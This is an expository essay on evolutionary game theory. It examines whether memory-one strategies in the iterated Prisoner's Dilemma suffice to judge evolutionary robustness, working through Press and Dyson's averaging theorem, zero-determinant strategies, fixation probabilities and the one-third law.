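# Whether memory-one strategies suffice to determine evolutionary robustness in iterated population games

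## The repeated game, the population and the question

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Both do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each does better by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. When the same two players meet repeatedly, each can respond to the other's past behaviour, which can make cooperation advantageous. Biologists call this mechanism direct reciprocity and use the repeated, or iterated, game to study how cooperation could evolve among individuals who would gain from defecting in any single encounter.

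A player of the repeated game could base each move on all earlier rounds, but most of the theory deals with memory-one strategies, which depend only on the last round. How safe this restriction is depends on the question, which here is evolutionary robustness. Suppose nearly everyone in a population plays one strategy, the resident. The resident is evolutionarily robust if natural selection does not favour any rare mutant strategy taking over the population. Considering only memory-one strategies may give the wrong answer about which residents are robust, because real mutants may have longer memories.

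### The game

In the donation game, a simple form of the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cooperator pays a cost C to give the other player a benefit B, where B is larger than C. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. Take B = 3 and C = 1 throughout, as Stewart and Plotkin did in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013). A player then earns, in one round:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
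|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 2 | S = −1 |
| Defect | T = 3 | P = 0 |

Defecting always earns 1 more than cooperating, because it saves the cost. But two defectors get 0 each, while two cooperators get 2 each. A pair cannot beat mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other, because T and S average to 1.

The repeated game has infinitely many rounds, and a player's score is the average payoff per round. The symbol s_XY denotes strategy X's score against strategy Y, so s_YX is Y's score in the same match and s_XX is X's score against a copy of itself.

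### Memory-one strategies

A memory-one strategy consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the last round: p_cc, p_cd, p_dc and p_dd. The player's own move comes first in each subscript, so p_cd is the probability of cooperating after the player cooperated and the opponent defected. Six of these strategies appear often in the literature.

| Strategy | (p_cc, p_cd, p_dc, p_dd) | Rule | What ALLD earns against it |
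|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | (1, 1, 1, 1) | Always cooperate | 3 |
| ALLD | (0, 0, 0, 0) | Always defect | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat (TFT) | (1, 0, 1, 0) | Repeat the opponent's last move | 0 |
| Generous tit-for-tat (GTFT) | (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3) | As TFT, but forgive two defections in three | 2 |
| Win-stay lose-shift (WSLS) | (1, 0, 0, 1) | Keep the last move if it earned 2 or 3, otherwise change it | 3/2 |
| Grim | (1, 0, 0, 0) | Cooperate only after mutual cooperation | 0 |

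The 2/3 in generous tit-for-tat is 1 − C/B, as defined in *Direct reciprocity between individuals that use different strategy spaces* (Schmid, Hilbe and colleagues, 2022); other writers apply the name to any tit-for-tat with some forgiveness. Grim needs only one round of memory, although its usual description, "cooperate until the opponent defects once, then defect forever", seems to require the whole history. After the first defection, the grim player defects, so the last outcome is never again mutual cooperation and the rule keeps prescribing defection. One round of memory can therefore carry information about earlier rounds, at least as long as nobody makes mistakes.

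### From two strategies to two scores

Let X play the probabilities p and Y the probabilities q. What X records as cd, Y records as dc, since each writes their own move first. Given the last outcome, the two players choose independently:

| Last outcome, X's move first | X cooperates with probability | Y cooperates with probability |
|---|---|---|
| cc | p_cc | q_cc |
| cd | p_cd | q_dc |
| dc | p_dc | q_cd |
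| dd | p_dd | q_dd |

Multiplying gives the chance of each next outcome. From cd, for instance, the pair moves to cc with probability p_cd × q_dc, and to dd with probability (1 − p_cd) × (1 − q_dc). The next outcome depends on the current one and on nothing earlier, which makes the match a Markov chain with four states. Over a long match the four outcomes normally settle into fixed frequencies v_cc, v_cd, v_dc and v_dd. These are the frequencies that one more round of play leaves unchanged, and the scores follow directly:

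s_XY = 2v_cc − v_cd + 3v_dc

s_YX = 2v_cc + 3v_cd − v_dc

Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, wrote such scores as a ratio of two determinants. Their "zero-determinant" strategies, which force a linear relation between the two players' scores, are named after that formula.

A small case shows the method at work. Let X be ALLD and let Y be any memory-one strategy. X never cooperates, so only dc and dd ever occur. Call f the fraction of rounds in which Y cooperates. Y cooperates with probability q_cd after a round in which Y cooperated, and with probability q_dd after a round in which Y defected, so in the long run

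f = f × q_cd + (1 − f) × q_dd, which gives f = q_dd / (1 − q_cd + q_dd).

ALLD earns 3f and Y earns −f. Against generous tit-for-tat, f is 2/3, so the defector gets 2 per round, the same as under mutual cooperation, while the generous player loses 2/3. Against WSLS, f is 1/2, because the WSLS player cooperates after every mutual defection and defects again one round later. The formula gives every entry in the last column of the table of strategies.

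For some pairs of strategies, the long-run payoffs depend on the first moves. If tit-for-tat and WSLS both open with cooperation, they cooperate forever and earn 2 each. If either opens with a defection, they cycle through cd, dd and dc (tit-for-tat's move first) and average 2/3 each. Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, gives this dependence as one reason to keep strategies' cooperation probabilities slightly away from 0 and 1. Stewart and Plotkin (2014), in *The collapse of cooperation in evolving games*, similarly assume that players err at a small rate ε, then calculate the scores in the limit as ε goes to zero.

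When tit-for-tat plays WSLS and errors are equally likely on every move, each player earns an average of (2 − 1 + 3 + 0)/4 = 1 at any error rate strictly between 0 and 1. Without errors, each of the four outcomes has exactly one successor and one predecessor, so if all four are equally frequent, they stay that way. Errors preserve this balance and ensure that the pair visits every outcome. With no errors at all, each player earns 2 if the pair starts with mutual cooperation and 2/3 otherwise, so even a vanishingly small error rate halves the cooperative payoff.

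### The population

Now put N players in a population where everyone plays everyone else. In the standard copying process, which Stewart and Plotkin use in both papers, chance picks two players at each step, and the first adopts the second's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + exp(σ × (first player's payoff − second player's payoff))).

The number σ is the strength of selection. Players with equal payoffs copy each other half the time. A player copies someone who is one point ahead with probability 0.73 when σ is 1, but only 0.5025 when σ is 0.01, where selection is weak and copying is close to random. Players sometimes copy a worse strategy under either value, so a disadvantageous mutant occasionally spreads. Copying can represent imitation among people, or birth and death among organisms.

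New strategies enter by mutation, which is usually assumed to be rare enough that each mutant's descendants either take over the whole population or die out before the next mutant appears. The chance that they take over is the mutant's fixation probability. For a neutral mutant, one that changes nobody's payoff, this probability is 1/N, where N is the population size. Theorists compare a mutant's fixation probability with 1/N to decide whether selection favours it.

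A strategy can win every match and still earn less than the rest of the population. In a population of 99 WSLS players and one ALLD mutant, the mutant beats every opponent, 3/2 to −1/2. But residents earn 2 when they meet one another, so each averages (98 × 2 − 1/2)/99, or about 1.97, compared with the mutant's 1.5. If chance raises the number of defectors to 48 out of 100, the two strategies earn the same, and beyond that point ALLD earns more. Defectors earn 0 against one another, and without that loss the payoffs would be equal at a much lower number of defectors.

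The contest between a resident Y and a mutant X depends on four scores: s_YY, s_YX, s_XY and s_XX. The last does not matter while there is only one mutant, but it matters more as the mutants multiply. Adami and Hintze (2012) made this their central point in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, arguing that a strategy must also play well against itself.

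### Why theorists stop at one round

A strategy that uses the last n rounds is defined by 4^n probabilities, which is four for one round, 16 for two and 64 for three. Even counting only deterministic strategies, in which every probability is 0 or 1, there are 16 with one round of memory, 65,536 with two, and about 1.8 × 10^19 with three. Schmid and colleagues typically try between 10^8 and 10^9 strategies in a simulation. Even 10^9 would cover only about one in 18 billion of the deterministic three-round strategies. Some strategies require an unbounded record of past rounds, so no finite n includes them.

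With longer memory, the main difficulty is searching through all possible opponents and understanding the results. Two rounds of memory turn the four-state chain for a single match into a sixteen-state chain, which a computer still handles easily. Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Conditional cooperation with longer memory* that a few two-round strategies are intuitive (for example, defect only after two defections in a row), but many others are hard to make sense of. Proofs also become increasingly difficult because the strategy space grows so quickly, as Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2024) note in *Adaptive dynamics of direct reciprocity with N rounds of memory*.

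One could defend the restriction on empirical grounds instead. Schmid and colleagues say that memory-one strategies approximate actual human and animal behaviour well. Glynatsi and colleagues accept that these strategies explain some of the regularities, but add that people often consider more than the last round, particularly in noisy games where players may defect by accident. That evidence does not look strong enough to rule out longer memories, and a robustness claim covers every possible mutant, including kinds nobody has observed. To justify the restriction, one would need a proof that the excluded strategies could not change whether a strategy counts as robust.

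### What people claimed, and four questions

In 2012, Press and Dyson claimed that when two players repeat the same game indefinitely, a longer memory gives no advantage over an opponent with memory one, so studying memory-one players "involves no loss of generality". Their claim was about pairs of players. The "evolutionary opponent" in their title is a single player who keeps adjusting his strategy to raise his own score, and they remarked in an aside that Darwinian evolution in a population does not strictly fit that description.

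The argument soon moved to populations. Adami and Hintze questioned whether zero-determinant strategies would last there, and suggested that a player able to recognise its own kind, by a visible tag or by probing an opponent with particular moves, would fare quite differently. Stewart and Plotkin kept the memory-one restriction in their 2013 paper. They acknowledged that a mutant's score against itself also counts in a population, but claimed that their results for a class of cooperative residents hold against opponents of any memory. In the supplement to their 2014 paper, they explained that by "without loss of generality" they meant that the memory-one strategies they identify as robust are robust against every opponent, however long its memory. They explicitly left open whether there are also robust strategies with longer memories.

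Lee, Harper and Fryer (2015) replied in *The Art of War* that considering only memory-one players is "not generally sufficient" for population games, unless one rules out all other strategies by axiom. Their objection rests on what a player has learned from everybody else, which is information that a two-player game does not contain.

The 2014 and 2015 statements conflict less than their wording suggests, because "sufficient" can mean several things, and an argument that settles the matter in one sense may not settle it in the others. It helps to separate four questions.

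**(a) Does a memory-one resident that resists all memory-one mutants resist all mutants?** Here the resident is memory-one, but the mutants can have any memory length. Three of the four scores come from matches that include a memory-one player, so Press and Dyson's result covers them. The fourth, s_XX, comes from a match between two long-memory mutants, so any proof must treat it separately.

**(b) Are all robust strategies memory-one?** A yes to (a) would show that certain memory-one residents are robust, but it would leave open whether any residents outside that space are robust too. A survey of only memory-one strategies would then produce a correct list of robust strategies, but the list might be incomplete.

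**(c) Does evolution among memory-one strategies predict evolution in a larger space?** Robustness concerns one resident strategy facing one mutant. How long a population spends at each strategy also depends on which mutants arise, how often they arise, and neutral drift, in which chance alone replaces one strategy with another of equal payoff. In a population of generous tit-for-tat players, for example, an ALLC mutant cooperates in every round and everyone earns 2, so neither strategy has a selective advantage and ALLC takes over with probability 1/N. An ALLD mutant that appears afterwards earns 3 from each cooperator. A larger strategy space contains more of these indirect routes to invasion, and also more strategies that might block them.

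**(d) Do any of these results hold when players use what they learn from other opponents?** The calculations so far attach one number, s_XY, to each pair of strategies, which assumes that how two players treat each other doesn't depend on their other matches. But a player in a population of 100 has 99 opponents to learn from. By pooling those histories, a player can estimate how common their own type is and, as Lee and colleagues propose, cooperate with the residents while their type is rare and defect against them once it is the majority. The score of X against Y then depends on who else is in the population, so no single four-state chain determines it.

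## Why a memory-one player's score does not depend on the opponent's longer memory

Suppose X decides each move from the last round alone, while Y consults the last thousand rounds. In an appendix to their 2012 paper, Press and Dyson proved that for any longer-memory strategy of Y's, there is a memory-one strategy that produces the same long-run frequencies of cc, cd, dc and dd against the same X. Both scores depend only on those frequencies, so replacing Y's strategy with the memory-one strategy changes neither player's score.

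The theorem takes X and Y as given and only then supplies the memory-one replacement, which may depend on both.

### Averaging over what X has forgotten

Call the last outcome o, and call everything Y remembers from before that round H. Let x and y be the two players' next moves. To find how often each pair of moves occurs in a long match, average over all histories, weighting each by how often it comes up:

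P(x, y) = Σ P(x, y | o, H) × P(o, H), summed over every o and H.

Given the full history, the players choose independently, so the joint probability is a product. X ignores H, so X's factor contains only o:

P(x, y) = Σ P(x | o) × P(y | o, H) × P(o, H).

Now split P(o, H) into P(H | o) × P(o) and collect everything that involves H:

P(x, y) = Σ_o P(x | o) × [Σ_H P(y | o, H) × P(H | o)] × P(o).

The bracket is Y's average response to outcome o, taken over the older histories H that occur with o. It depends only on o, so it defines a memory-one strategy, Y′. If X also used H, both players' factors would be inside the inner sum, and the average of their product would generally not equal the product of their averages.

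In the long run, outcome frequencies are the same from one round to the next, so P(x, y) on the left of the last line and P(o) on the right stand for the same four numbers. One more round of X against Y′ would therefore leave these frequencies unchanged. If only one set of frequencies has that property, a match between X and Y′ must produce it in the long run. If several do, the long-run frequencies also depend on the opening moves, and the equivalence can fail.

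Press and Dyson write that, from X's side, Y's longer history is "merely a peculiar kind of random number generator". X responds the same way whether Y cooperates after cd because of something that happened 50 rounds ago or because of a coin toss.

In a second appendix, Press and Dyson let Y change strategy after every round. They average Y's probability of cooperating over all the rounds in a long match that follow cc, and do the same for the other three outcomes. Each transition probability is linear in Y's probability of cooperating, so a player who used these four averages throughout would have the same expected transitions. Y therefore cannot avoid the effect of X's strategy by switching before the match reaches a steady state.

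### A worked example: tit-for-two-tats

Let Y play tit-for-two-tats, defecting only if X defected in both of the last two rounds, and let X cooperate with probability p in every round. Y′ is found from Y's average response to each outcome, with Y's move written first.

After cc or dc, X has just cooperated, so Y cooperates for certain. After dd, Y's defection shows that X had defected in the two rounds before that one. X has now defected again, so Y defects.

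The remaining outcome, cd, is the only one where the older history makes a difference. X has just defected, and Y will forgive this only if X cooperated one round earlier. Y's own cooperation is a clue, because it shows that X cooperated in at least one of the two rounds before the last. The chance of that is 1 − (1 − p)², which equals p(2 − p). The chance that X cooperated in the more recent of those two rounds is p. Dividing the second by the first, Y cooperates after cd with probability 1/(2 − p), so

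Y′ = (1, 1/(2 − p), 1, 0).

This is (1, 2/3, 1, 0) when p = 1/2, and (1, 10/11, 1, 0) when p = 9/10.

To check the first case, note that tit-for-two-tats cooperates in 1 − (1/2)² = 3/4 of all rounds. Let g be the fraction of rounds in which Y′ cooperates. Y′ always cooperates after X cooperates. After X defects, Y′ cooperates with probability 2/3 if Y′ cooperated in that round, and otherwise not at all. So

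g = 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 × g, which gives g = 3/4.

X's moves are random, so they are independent of Y's moves in the same round. The frequencies of cc, cd, dc and dd (X's move first) are therefore 3/8, 1/8, 3/8 and 1/8 in both matches. X earns 3 × 3/4 − 1/2 = 1.75 and Y earns 3 × 1/2 − 3/4 = 0.75. When p = 9/10, the same calculation gives g = 99/100, which again matches tit-for-two-tats.

But the replacement is different for each X. Here is what happens if Y keeps the strategy (1, 2/3, 1, 0), which was correct for p = 1/2, and the opponent changes:

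| X's strategy | Memory-one equivalent of tit-for-two-tats | X's score against tit-for-two-tats | X's score against (1, 2/3, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate with probability 1/2 | (1, 2/3, 1, 0) | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Cooperate with probability 9/10 | (1, 10/11, 1, 0) | 2.07 | 1.99 |
| Alternate between cooperating and defecting | (1, 1, 1, 0) | 2.5 | 2 |

No single memory-one strategy can replace tit-for-two-tats in a population with several kinds of opponent. Two tit-for-two-tats players who start by cooperating earn 2 each, and so do two players of (1, 2/3, 1, 0). But a mutant who cooperates nine times in ten earns more than 2 against tit-for-two-tats and less than 2 against (1, 2/3, 1, 0). The mutant could therefore do better than the residents in a large population of tit-for-two-tats players, but anyone who had replaced the residents with (1, 2/3, 1, 0) would conclude the opposite.

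### The best reply to a memory-one player

The theorem also implies that Y cannot raise its best possible score against X by using a longer memory, because some memory-one strategy can match any result Y can reach, including the best one. Levínský, Neyman and Zelený prove a more general version in *Should I Remember More Than You?* by treating Y's problem as a Markov decision process, a standard model of one person making repeated choices in a changing situation.

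An opponent Y of a memory-one player X faces only four situations, one for each possible outcome of the last round. That outcome fixes X's probability of cooperating, and Y's choice then determines Y's expected payoff and the chances of each next outcome. Earlier rounds affect neither, so Y has no reason to treat two rounds differently if they follow the same outcome. Y also doesn't need to randomise, because some fixed choice in each situation is at least as good as any mixture. Levínský and colleagues show more generally that against a player who uses the last k rounds, some deterministic strategy that uses the last k rounds is a best reply.

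To find the most that any opponent can earn against a memory-one player, it is enough to try the 16 deterministic memory-one strategies. For WSLS, the maximum can be found without trying them all. WSLS cooperates only if the two players' last moves matched. When WSLS is about to cooperate, its opponent Y can cooperate and earn 2, and WSLS will cooperate again. If Y defects instead, it earns 3, but WSLS will defect in the next round. Y must then defect and earn 0 to make WSLS cooperate again, because cooperating would earn −1 and leave WSLS defecting. Exploiting WSLS therefore averages at most 3/2 per round, while cooperating earns 2, so no opponent can average more than 2 against WSLS, however long its memory.

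There are also cases where Y can do with less memory than X. A reactive strategy looks only at the opponent's moves. Lesigang, Hilbe and Glynatsi (2025), in *Can I afford to remember less than you?*, prove that in games like the donation game, against a reactive strategy that uses the last n moves, some best reply uses only the player's own last n − 1 moves. When n is 1, Y needs no memory at all. Suppose X cooperates with probability a after Y cooperates and b after Y defects. If Y cooperates in a fraction r of rounds, Y earns

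3 × (b + (a − b) × r) − r.

This is a straight line in r, so always cooperating or always defecting is optimal. The result depends on the game being additive, which means each player's payoff is the sum of one part set by their own move and one part set by the other player's. Lesigang and colleagues show that the result fails for some non-additive Prisoner's Dilemmas.

For a population, one also needs to know what X earns, and the best reply alone does not determine that. *Reactive learning strategies for iterated games* (McAvoy and Nowak, 2019) describes every pair of scores that can arise against a given memory-one player whose four probabilities all lie strictly between 0 and 1. Plotted on a plane, these pairs fill a polygon with at most 11 corners, each produced by one of 11 particular deterministic memory-one replies. Calculating the scores for those 11 replies therefore gives the full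 range of possible scores against opponents of any memory length.

In *Payoff equivalence and complete strategy spaces of direct reciprocity*, LaPorte, Hilbe and colleagues (2026) call a class of strategies payoff-complete if, against any member, every opponent has a replacement within the class that leaves both scores unchanged. They prove that the memory-one strategies are payoff-complete, even when later rounds count for less. The class of reactive strategies that use the opponent's last two moves is not payoff-complete. For example, one player in this class cooperates after two cooperations, cooperates with probability 0.85 after one cooperation and one defection, and defects after two defections. With B = 3 and C = 1, no strategy in the class earns more than 2 against this player, but an opponent who alternates between cooperating and defecting earns 3 × 0.85 − 0.5 = 2.05. Alternating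 requires remembering one's own last move, which the class excludes, so a researcher who searched only within the class could mistake the player's strategy for a stable one.

### How zero-determinant strategies follow

Because Y's longer memory does not affect X's score, Press and Dyson could work out what X can force on any opponent by studying only memory-one opponents. This led them to zero-determinant (ZD) strategies.

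Their derivation starts from the linear equations for the long-run frequencies of the four-state chain. Cramer's rule, a textbook method for solving such equations with determinants, then gives a formula for the average of any quantity f that depends on the outcome of a round. It uses the determinant D(f) of this four-by-four array, with p for X's probabilities and q for Y's:

| Outcome, X's move first | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
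|---|---|---|---|---|
| cc | p_cc × q_cc − 1 | p_cc − 1 | q_cc − 1 | f_cc |
| cd | p_cd × q_dc | p_cd − 1 | q_dc | f_cd |
| dc | p_dc × q_cd | p_dc | q_cd − 1 | f_dc |
| dd | p_dd × q_dd | p_dd | q_dd | f_dd |

The long-run average of f is D(f)/D(1), where D(1) has ones throughout the last column. Using X's payoffs, S_X = (2, −1, 3, 0), as f gives s_XY. Using Y's payoffs, S_Y = (2, 3, −1, 0), gives s_YX. A determinant is linear in each column, so for any three numbers α, β and γ,

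α × s_XY + β × s_YX + γ = D(α × S_X + β × S_Y + γ) / D(1).

Column 2 contains only X's probabilities. If X chooses them so that column 2 equals α × S_X + β × S_Y + γ, the second and fourth columns are identical. A determinant with two identical columns is zero, so

α × s_XY + β × s_YX + γ = 0, whatever Y does.

Generous tit-for-tat, (1, 2/3, 1, 2/3), is an example. Its column 2 is (0, −1/3, 1, 2/3), which is −1/3 times Y's payoffs plus 2/3. Hence −s_YX/3 + 2/3 = 0, and every opponent earns exactly 2. For tit-for-tat, column 2 is (0, −1, 1, 0), a quarter of the difference between X's payoffs and Y's, so the two players' scores must be equal.

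X can also demand a larger share. The strategy (0.8, 0.3, 0.5, 0) makes column 2 equal to one tenth of S_X − 2 × S_Y, so X always earns twice as much as Y. An opponent who always cooperates gets 8/7 per round, and X gets 16/7. Press and Dyson called such strategies extortionate. The generous ZD strategies that matter in populations give the opponent the larger share whenever the two scores differ.

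A shorter argument needs no determinant. Each entry in column 2 is X's probability of cooperating in the next round, minus 1 if X has just cooperated. *Unbeatable Tit-for-Tat as a Zero-Determinant Strategy* (2021) describes it as the difference between X's strategy and "Repeat", the strategy of always making the same move again. It is therefore the expected change in X's cooperation from one round to the next. Over a whole match these changes add up to at most 1 in either direction, because a probability must stay between 0 and 1. Their average per round therefore approaches zero as the match gets longer, however Y chooses moves. Any combination of payoffs equal to column 2 must also have a long-run average of zero.

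### When the opening moves matter

The determinant formula does not always give a score, because its denominator, D(1), can be zero. The mathematician Kevin O'Bryant pointed this out in August 2012 in a comment on *Zero-Determinant Strategies in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Shulman, 2012), a blog post about Press and Dyson's paper. Shulman replied with the example of two tit-for-tat players, for whom every entry in column 1 is zero, so the formula gives 0/0. This happens because the pair may cooperate forever, defect forever, or take turns defecting forever, depending on how they start.

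Shulman left open whether a ZD strategy could fail to enforce its relation in such a case. It cannot fail, because the average change in X's behaviour is zero in all of these patterns. Two tit-for-tat players, for example, end up with equal scores whichever pattern they fall into.

The averaging theorem fails more easily. Suppose X plays tit-for-tat, opening with cooperation, while Y defects in round one and tosses a coin in round two. On heads, Y cooperates in round two and then keeps alternating between defection and cooperation, so the players take turns exploiting each other and average 1 each. On tails, Y defects forever, and both earn 0 from round two on. Y's expected score is therefore 1/2.

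The averaging recipe does not produce a Y′ that earns 1/2. In the long run, Y always cooperates after defecting against a cooperator, because that outcome recurs only while the players alternate, and the single coin toss in round two has no weight in a long-run average. Y′ therefore always cooperates after that outcome, alternates forever, and earns 1. If Y′ had even a small probability of defecting there, it would eventually fall into permanent mutual defection and earn 0, so no value of that probability gives 1/2. Other memory-one strategies do earn 1/2 against tit-for-tat, such as cooperating at random a quarter of the time.

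Cases like this cannot arise if all eight probabilities of X and Y′ lie strictly between 0 and 1. As McAvoy and Nowak note, the chain then has a single set of long-run frequencies, which the opening moves do not affect. LaPorte and colleagues prove their version of the theorem for games in which later rounds count for less, where the opening moves are part of the calculation. They leave a general treatment of undiscounted games for future work.

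### What the theorem does not cover in a population

When a long-memory mutant plays a copy of itself, both players have long memories, so the proof fails at the step that moves X's factor outside the inner sum.

The theorem does not limit a mutant's score against its own kind, because two long-memory players can coordinate in a way that averaging destroys. Suppose a strategy alternates between cooperating for two rounds and defecting for two rounds, but defects whenever the two players' last moves differed. Two such players who start in step repeat cc, cc, dd, dd and earn 1 each. Averaging turns the strategy into one that cooperates half the time after cc and half the time after dd. Two players of the averaged strategy randomize independently, so after cc they make different moves half the time, which the original pair never did, and both defect in the round after that. Over a long match,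 they cooperate in only a third of their moves and earn 2/3 each.

The same gap appears whenever a long-memory mutant meets another long-memory strategy. When several memory-one strategies are present, each may require a different replacement for the mutant, as with tit-for-two-tats.

For every pair of scores that a two-round strategy can produce against a memory-one resident, some memory-one strategy produces the same pair. But LaPorte and colleagues point out that a randomly drawn two-round mutant may be more or less likely to produce those scores than a randomly drawn memory-one mutant. A simulation can therefore give different results in the two strategy spaces, even though the same pairs of scores are possible in both.

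### Does longer memory give no advantage?

Press and Dyson's claim that longer memory gives no advantage is correct for Y's match with one memory-one player. *Players Can Succeed with Less Memory in Game Settings* (2025), a Max Planck Society press release about Lesigang and colleagues' work, puts the claim more broadly, crediting Press and Dyson with showing that having more memory than one's opponent gives no strategic advantage. Stewart and Plotkin relied on the theorem when they limited their 2013 analysis of populations to memory-one players.

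In July 2012, a few months after the paper came out, Shulman objected to a broad reading of it, mainly the claim in blogs and news reports that extortion had replaced tit-for-tat as the leading strategy. He argued that tit-for-tat owed its reputation to tournaments and models with many players, where it does well by having many high-scoring matches, although it never outscores its opponent in a match. Extortionate strategies do well when they face the same opponent throughout, especially one who adapts to them. Shulman accepted the averaging theorem but objected that people had turned a result about one opponent into a claim about populations.

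Shulman also helps explain an apparent contradiction in Press and Dyson's paper. They claim that memory gives Y no advantage, yet they suggest that a Y who understands what an extortioner is doing might refuse to cooperate until the extortioner offers better terms. Shulman observed that a player who switches tactics like this could be described as following one very long-memory strategy, which would seem to mean that Y gains from a long memory. The theorem does not apply to this case, because holding out benefits Y only if X eventually responds by changing strategy, and X is then no longer a fixed memory-one player.

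Another objection is that Y cannot average over a match that hasn't happened yet. Roemheld (2013), in *Evolutionary Extortion and Mischief*, a bachelor's thesis at Heidelberg University, replied that this doesn't matter because, once the match is over, one can see that some memory-one strategy would have led to the same play, even if Y could not have known which one. This is a good defence of the theorem, which only claims that such a strategy exists, but it is less reassuring for a player who must choose a strategy in advance. Press and Dyson say that Y would have to play or simulate a long match to calculate the replacement, and a player with a longer memory may be better able to learn what kind of opponent they face.

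That possibility matters most when a player must use the same strategy against many opponents. Each memory-one opponent has a memory-one best reply, but the best reply to one may do badly against another. In *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies*, Glynatsi and Knight (2020) compared strategies optimised for this setting and found that those with longer memory could outperform memory-one strategies. In *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018) calculated fixation probabilities for all pairs of 164 strategies. Players with long memories did better in these populations than many strategies that perform well in two-player matches. Both results are consistent with Press and Dyson's theorem, which allows a different memory-one replacement for every opponent.

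## What it takes to resist replacement in a finite population

Press and Dyson's theorem leaves only one score open, s_XX, which a mutant X gets against another X. Whether this matters depends on how we define a resident Y's resistance to X.

### Nash equilibrium, evolutionary stability and robustness

Y is a Nash equilibrium if no strategy scores more against Y than Y does:

s_XY ≤ s_YY for every X.

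Y is an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, if for every other strategy X,

s_XY < s_YY, or s_XY = s_YY and s_XX < s_YX.

John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) in 1973 for very large populations. A rare mutant X in such a population meets almost only residents, so its score against them normally determines whether it can spread. If X scores as well against the resident Y as Y does against itself, the few meetings with other mutants decide the outcome, and the second ESS condition requires Y to score higher against X than X does against itself.

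Evolutionary robustness concerns the whole takeover in a finite population: Y is robust if no mutant's fixation probability exceeds 1/N.

Generous tit-for-tat is a Nash equilibrium because every opponent earns exactly 2 against it, but it is not an ESS because ALLC ties with it in every match. Ties like this are so common in repeated games that an ESS rarely exists, which is why Stewart and Plotkin prefer robustness, a condition that tolerates neutral replacement. Generous tit-for-tat isn't robust either when selection is weak. An ALLD mutant also earns 2 from each resident but leaves that resident with −2/3, so the residents earn less than the mutants as ALLD spreads.

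Akin (2012), in *The Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, worked out which cooperative memory-one strategies are Nash equilibria against opponents of any memory. Suppose Y opens with cooperation and has p_cc = 1. With B = 3 and C = 1, Akin's conditions are

p_dc ≤ 3(1 − p_cd) and p_dd ≤ 2(1 − p_cd),

with one exception, the strategy of always repeating one's own last move, which satisfies both conditions but is not an equilibrium. WSLS passes easily (0 ≤ 3 and 1 ≤ 2). Generous tit-for-tat passes with equality in both, and ALLC fails the first. When both inequalities are strict, Akin calls the strategy "good": an opponent can then earn 2 only by letting Y earn 2 as well.

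### The probability of taking over

Suppose j of the N players are mutants. Each mutant plays j − 1 other mutants and N − j residents, while each resident plays j mutants and N − j − 1 other residents. The mutants' average payoff therefore exceeds the residents' by

d_j = [(j − 1)s_XX + (N − j)s_XY − j × s_YX − (N − j − 1)s_YY] / (N − 1).

The number of mutants changes only when a player copies someone of the other type. Under the copying rule, the population is γ_j = exp(−σd_j) times as likely to lose a mutant as to gain one. This ratio is below 1 when mutants have the higher payoff and above 1 when they have the lower one.

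Let φ_j be the probability that j mutants eventually take over, so that φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. From j mutants, the next change leads to j − 1 or j + 1. Traulsen and Hauert (2008), in *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics*, show that this implies

φ_(j+1) − φ_j = γ_j × (φ_j − φ_(j−1)).

Each additional mutant thus raises the chance of a takeover by γ_j times as much as the one before. The N increases must add up to 1, and the first of them is φ_1, the fixation probability ρ of a single mutant. Hence

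ρ = 1 / (1 + γ_1 + γ_1γ_2 + … + γ_1γ_2⋯γ_(N−1)).

For a neutral mutant, every γ_j is 1, so the N terms in the denominator each equal 1 and ρ is 1/N. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco derived the formula for this copying process at any strength of selection in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* (2006). Stewart and Plotkin's two papers misplace the payoff terms in the formula, so their version does not lead to the weak-selection criterion they state, although that criterion is correct.

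### The criterion under weak selection

When σ is small, γ_j is about 1 − σd_j, and a product of several γ's is about 1 minus σ times the sum of their d's. The difference d_1 appears in all N − 1 products in the denominator, d_2 in N − 2 of them, and d_j in N − j. So

ρ ≈ 1/N + (σ/N²) × [(N − 1)d_1 + (N − 2)d_2 + … + d_(N−1)].

Selection favours the mutant if the bracket is positive. Substituting the formula for d_j and adding up gives the condition for Y to be robust against X:

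(N − 2)s_XX + (2N − 1)s_XY ≤ (N + 1)s_YX + 2(N − 2)s_YY.

In a population of two, this reduces to s_XY ≤ s_YX, so all that counts is who wins the match. That fits Stewart and Plotkin's finding that defecting strategies do best in very small populations. When N is large, dividing by N leaves

s_XX + 2s_XY ≤ s_YX + 2s_YY.

Scores against residents count twice as much as scores against mutants because of the weights N − j. Every mutant lineage begins with a single player, and most die out before they grow large. Without selection, the number of mutants would move away from j an average of 2(N − j)/N times before reaching 0 or N, so a payoff difference has more chances to affect the outcome when mutants are few. Averaging the mutants' share with these weights gives one third. Traulsen and Hauert describe this as an invader meeting its own type a third of the time and the other type two thirds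 of the time.

Equivalently, the criterion asks which type earns more when one player in three is a mutant. Theorists call this the one-third law. It does not depend on the copying rule used here, because *Universality of weak selection* (2010) derives it for a general class of processes in which one player compares payoffs with another and may copy the other's strategy.

The criterion also includes the residents' score against the mutant, s_YX, so a mutant can gain by lowering that score even if its own payoff stays the same. Akin points out that evolution differs here from classical game theory, where players care only about their own payoffs. In evolution, a player whose payoff rises may still lose ground if a competitor's payoff rises more.

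### The criterion under strong selection

In their 2014 paper, Stewart and Plotkin define robustness under strong selection by what happens to the first mutant. A single mutant is ahead of the residents if

(N − 1)s_XY > s_YX + (N − 2)s_YY,

which becomes s_XY > s_YY as N grows. A resident is robust in this sense if s_XY ≤ s_YY for every X, which is the Nash condition again.

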